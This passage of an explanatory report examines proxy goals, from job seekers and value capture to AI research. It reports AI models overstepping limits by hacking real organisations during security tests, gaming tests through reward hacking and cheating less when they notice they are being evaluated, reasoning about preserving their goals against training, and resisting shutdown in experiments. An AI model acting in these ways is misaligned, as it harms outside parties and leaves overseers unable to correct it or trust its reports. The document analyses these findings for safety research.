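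| Average | Upper half on maximising | Lower half on maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job, out of 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings at the start of the search, out of 9 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings at the end, out of 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |

Maximisers earned 20% more but were less satisfied. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for university rank, grades, subject and several other characteristics, though these analyses covered only the hundred or so students who had accepted a job and provided the necessary information.

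This does not show that Joan would be happier if she stopped looking for the highest salary. Nobody assigned the students a way of searching, and maximisers already felt worse in November, when the search had barely begun. They may have been more anxious or harder to please. Iyengar and colleagues reply that maximisers fantasised more about other jobs and wished more often that they had pursued other options, and that these differences accounted for their lower satisfaction even after allowing for their mood in November. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because wishing one had looked at more jobs is partly a form of dissatisfaction with the one accepted.

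The students also rated their jobs before starting them. A salary that stays higher for years might be worth a few months of anxiety, but the study did not follow the students long enough to test this.

Satisfaction is also only a proxy for whether people achieved their goals. A student who takes a tiring job to support her parents may get exactly what she wanted and still give it a 6. Another may be content because she has stopped noticing what she gave up. In *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) point out that preferences vary considerably, often because of subtle outside influences. They suggest that people maintain an illusion of consistency, and that those who fail to notice the changes may feel better for it. If so, a high satisfaction score could conceal the loss of a goal. The study of job seekers therefore shows that students can get higher salaries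 without being more satisfied, but it doesn't show whether salary or satisfaction was closer to what they wanted.

### Leaving the decision to a coin

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt describes an experiment in which people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, tossed a virtual coin. One side meant making a change and the other meant leaving things as they were. People who tossed the side for change were more likely to make one, and six months later they reported being happier, on average, than those who tossed the other side. Because the toss was random, differences in personality are unlikely to explain the gap in happiness.

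The result of the toss affected the volunteers' happiness, which suggests they had been too reluctant to change. If they had been undecided because their options were about equally good, the result should have made little difference. They may have had the right goals but overestimated how bad the change would be, or given too much weight to the discomfort of making it.

The result applies to people who were undecided enough to consult a coin, so it gives no reason to think that someone settled in her job would gain by leaving it. It also relies on self-reports, and people who changed their lives may have wanted to believe that the change had worked. It doesn't show that tossing a coin is better than thinking, since most of the volunteers had presumably thought hard before they tossed.

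### When a measure takes over

These studies mostly treat a person's goals as fixed while she tries to name or achieve them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a measure can change the goals themselves. In what he calls *value capture*, someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it guide her decisions. For example, a person who wants to be healthy buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps.

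A person can use a number as a guide without undergoing value capture. If Joan treats her salary as a rough sign of how her life is going, she can still notice when it is a poor guide. Once the salary has replaced her idea of a good life, she has nothing to check it against. This resembles Mill's account of how people come to love money, but Nguyen pays particular attention to ready-made measures from institutions, such as step targets and university rankings, which were not designed around any one person's values. The maximisers in the job study relied more on rankings, advice and comparisons with their peers, but the researchers did not test whether this changed what they valued.

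Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear exactly what, since proxies can also be useful. Someone who counts steps may walk more and be healthier for it. Value capture is therefore harmful only if the person loses more from the narrower goal than she gains from having one she can act on. Nguyen shows how that could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

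A measure can also do damage without changing anyone's values. Neth imagines an academic department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. At first they do more research, but eventually they fill the journals with variations on the same paper. They may know that the work is unoriginal. The department gets poor research because it rewards the wrong thing, while its members competently pursue their own careers.

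In a 2024 review, Yohan John and colleagues call this kind of breakdown *proxy failure*. They argue that whenever people or organisms gain by scoring well on an imperfect measure, there is pressure for the measure to become a worse guide to the goal behind it. This is a broader version of Goodhart's law, and they apply it to brains and evolution as well as to schools and markets. They also say the failure is often only partial.

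In the commentary *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) supports this account but thinks economists need to take it further. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps animals learn by signalling when a reward is better or worse than expected. That system evolved where resources were scarce, and companies can now sell products that stimulate it directly and harm people's health. An economist who assumes that people buy what benefits them will count these sales as a success. Sacco recommends rewarding well-being and sustainability directly instead of proxies that are easy to exploit.

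An institution can reward well-being only by measuring it, so it will still be rewarding a proxy. Sacco also takes survival and health to be the organism's implicit goal, but a person may knowingly risk her health for something she cares about more. Biology can explain why addictive products are hard to resist, but that explanation doesn't determine what anyone ought to want.

The review by John and colleagues has a different limitation. Proxy failures are memorable, and several have names, while successes, such as a school's test scores rising because its pupils have learned more, do not. A collection of failures can show how measures go wrong in many settings, but not what proportion of measures do. To estimate that proportion, researchers would have to choose a set of measures before anyone knew how they would turn out, then track both the scores and the goals behind them.

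## Evidence from AI systems trained on imperfect goals

Researchers can track both a score and the goal behind it more easily in AI systems than in schools or markets. They can give a system a goal they know to be flawed, vary its skill, and measure how well it does what they really wanted. A system that scores well by exploiting a flaw in its goal, without doing what its designers intended, is *reward hacking*. A more skilled system might be better at finding such flaws, but it might also be better at working out what people meant.

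In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed goals in several simulated settings, varying factors such as model size and training length. More capable agents often did better on the stated goal and worse on the true one. In a traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled some of the cars near a slip road. The designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a higher average speed. Larger models learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the many cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. In some cases, behaviour looked fine until the agent reached a certain level of skill, then changed abruptly.

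Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a different pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied language models that learn from a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A larger reward model stood in for people's real preferences, so the researchers could measure both scores. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score roughly followed this curve:

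true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10. More accurate reward models reduced this decline, and using a larger language model to write the answers did not increase it. In this experiment, the quality of the proxy and the strength of selection mattered more than the skill of the system pursuing the proxy.

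### Whether newer models cheat more

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from 2025, found that GPT-5 deceived people less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, so more capable models are not always more dishonest. GPT-5 still broke explicit promises in some tests. In one test, it was deceptive 3.4% of the time when the instructions stated its goal weakly and 21% of the time when they stated it strongly, in terms such as "your only goal". The model's skill was the same in both cases, so the difference looks like an effect of optimisation pressure.

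The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a bigger improvement. On a set of tasks that offer a model obvious chances to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time. The next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But peralice then took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added a sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour:

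| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less even without the sentence, but a low cheating rate on a test is only a proxy for honesty. The model may have become more honest, and it may also have become better at noticing tests. On an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. Peralice calls these findings, which come from a few days' work, very tentative. They fit the worrying explanation that training has mostly removed the kinds of cheating that are easy to detect.

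These comparisons can't isolate the effect of skill. Pan et al. kept the flawed goal fixed and changed the agent, whereas companies repair bad goals and train against known forms of cheating while they make models more capable. The recent figures are therefore good evidence that more skill need not mean more reward hacking, but much weaker evidence that skill itself makes a model more faithful to what people want.

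### Reckless pursuit of a task

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

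Anthropic first regarded the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. It now thinks two faults in the models contributed, namely biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen during the incident, without the preceding history, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

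If completing the exercise is worth 1 in a simulation and breaking into a real company's system is worth −100, an agent that maximises expected utility should continue only if it is more than about 99% sure that it is in a simulation. A model could therefore believe that its surroundings were probably fake and still have a decisive reason to stop. A model that continued either was far too confident or gave too little weight to harming outsiders. The reruns suggest that Mythos 5 gave this harm too little weight, since stronger evidence of danger made so little difference. But it must have given the harm some weight, because it did eventually stop.

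The distinction between a bad belief and a bad goal may also be less clear-cut in these cases. If an agent's desire to finish a task distorts its beliefs, better planning will not correct the distortion. In one of the milder examples Anthropic had seen before, Claude Fable 5 was running a simulated business and found a rationalisation for fixing prices, a practice it had previously called unethical.

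Other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was significantly less likely to go ahead, so a missing instruction seems to explain more of its behaviour than of Mythos 5's. An internal research model first concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because the model kept going in most of Anthropic's reruns.

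Anthropic accepts that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a mistaken set-up can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

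Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real environment.

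Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. It found examples during training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and extra alignment training reduced the problem. These findings count against the idea that optimising an imperfect goal inevitably makes a model deceive itself. However, Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

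### Protecting goals from training

Models can also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe examples they noticed while reviewing tests for Apollo Research. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce whatever it did, and so affect how later models behaved. It did this unprompted, in tests that did not mention training or future models. Sometimes it treated this possibility as a reason to avoid a bad action.

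In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The reasoning has roughly this form:

1. What I do now will affect the goals of later models.
2. Later models should pursue goal *G*.
3. So I should act now in a way that helps to preserve *G*.

These steps don't depend on *G* being good. The conclusion is reassuring if *G* is honesty, but if *G* is a mistake that training has not yet removed, the model has the same reason to protect it, perhaps by behaving well until training is over. Bostrom made this point about goal preservation, and it now appears in the recorded reasoning of a real model. Joan would be in a similar position if she had come to love money for its own sake and refused a month's leave because she might enjoy it and stop caring about her salary.

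A model could make this error even while trying to do what its developers want, because it may be wrong about what that is. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of its values but concludes that it should always follow instructions, when the test actually rewards refusing dangerous ones. If that model tried to protect what it took to be its developers' goal, it would resist training that might correct its mistake. A model that took its doubts about the goal seriously would have a reason to let training change it.

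It is unclear how much the reasoning affects what GLM-5.3 does. Højmark and Newman think it probably grew out of the model's efforts during training to work out what would earn a reward. If so, the reasoning may be a habit left over from seeking rewards and may not reflect a lasting desire to keep any goal. Anthropic later concluded about its own incidents that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The same caution should apply when a model's written reasoning seems benevolent.

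### Whether models resist being switched off

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the evidence does not yet support fears of an AI system that causes a catastrophe and refuses to stop. He concentrates on the experiment he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

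That sounds alarming, but the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that anyone objected to their finishing it. Instructions to comply with shutdown made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Give it priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

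Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when told that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them, which should have given an agent trying to survive even more reason to resist. These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to complete an ambiguous assignment rather than save themselves.

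Thorstad adds that no model in the maths experiment could cause significant harm, and that one study of one task is a weak basis for predictions about catastrophes. He compares a model to his dog, who wants to eat something in the street but drops it when told to. A model can prefer to continue a task and still prefer to stop when asked. A request to stop is also evidence that something may be going badly wrong, as in the off-switch game.

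Thorstad makes a similar reply to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that every goal that fits a model's training is equally likely. Training would then barely constrain how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes doesn't need separate lessons about albino snakes, and that current models generalise from experience in much the same way.

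This is a good reply to the theorem, and his reading of the shutdown experiment also seems right. But the Claude incidents make it harder to rely on models' experience in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic had never tested them on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When given one, models that presumably knew hacking strangers was wrong did it anyway. Too strong an attachment to the task was enough, without any desire to survive or gain power. Thorstad's dog obeys when someone is there to tell him to drop it, but these models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

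### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic argues that Claude should accept correction because training is imperfect. A model might end up with harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it, so people need to be able to find and fix such errors. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to escape legitimate oversight.

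Accepting correction can be the better choice even for a model that probably has good values. As a made-up example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of having good values. Accepting correction loses 1 unit if its values are good, because people will sometimes stop it from doing something useful, and resisting correction loses 1,000 units if its values are bad. Neither choice loses anything otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.9 units from accepting correction and 100 from resisting it. Accepting correction is better whenever the chance of bad values is above about 0.1%.

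This argument might not apply to a model that has become almost certain its values are good, like the machine in the dispute over "fully updated deference". Anthropic therefore wants Claude's commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. The company treats doubt about a model's goals as a reason for people to build in restraint, whether or not the model shares that doubt. Anthropic admits that, as a result, a model with good values will sometimes give way when it is right.

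The rules may also be mistaken. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that Anthropic expects the constitution to "change in important ways in the future". It also argues that the behaviour developers aim for now will strongly influence later, more powerful models. If so, a mistake in today's rules could persist in those models even after the constitution is revised.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. *微软公布AI控制行为准则* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that Microsoft would count any breach as a failure to meet its standard. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human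 control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

This last rule addresses the fault in Anthropic's simulated exercise, where a model could succeed only by going outside the stated limits. Microsoft's draft would have the model report that the task was impossible. Like quantilising, the rule can work without identifying what the model's goal leaves out, but it protects only what the limits cover. The instructions in the real incidents set no limits on which systems the models could attack, so a model that checked only for explicit prohibitions might have continued.

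Restraint can also make a model less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between shorter and longer games, so that they would have no reason to avoid being switched off. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but to choose at random between a short game and a long one. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long one ten. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect ten, while one of these agents would collect 5.5 on average. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls this loss a safety tax and asks whether the danger is great enough to justify it. Microsoft's rule probably reduces usefulness less, because a model following it gives up only the tasks it could not complete within the rules.

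Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic can assume that its models will follow its rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on its draft code when it asked for six weeks of public comments. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. Anthropic already had a constitution when it trained Mythos 5.
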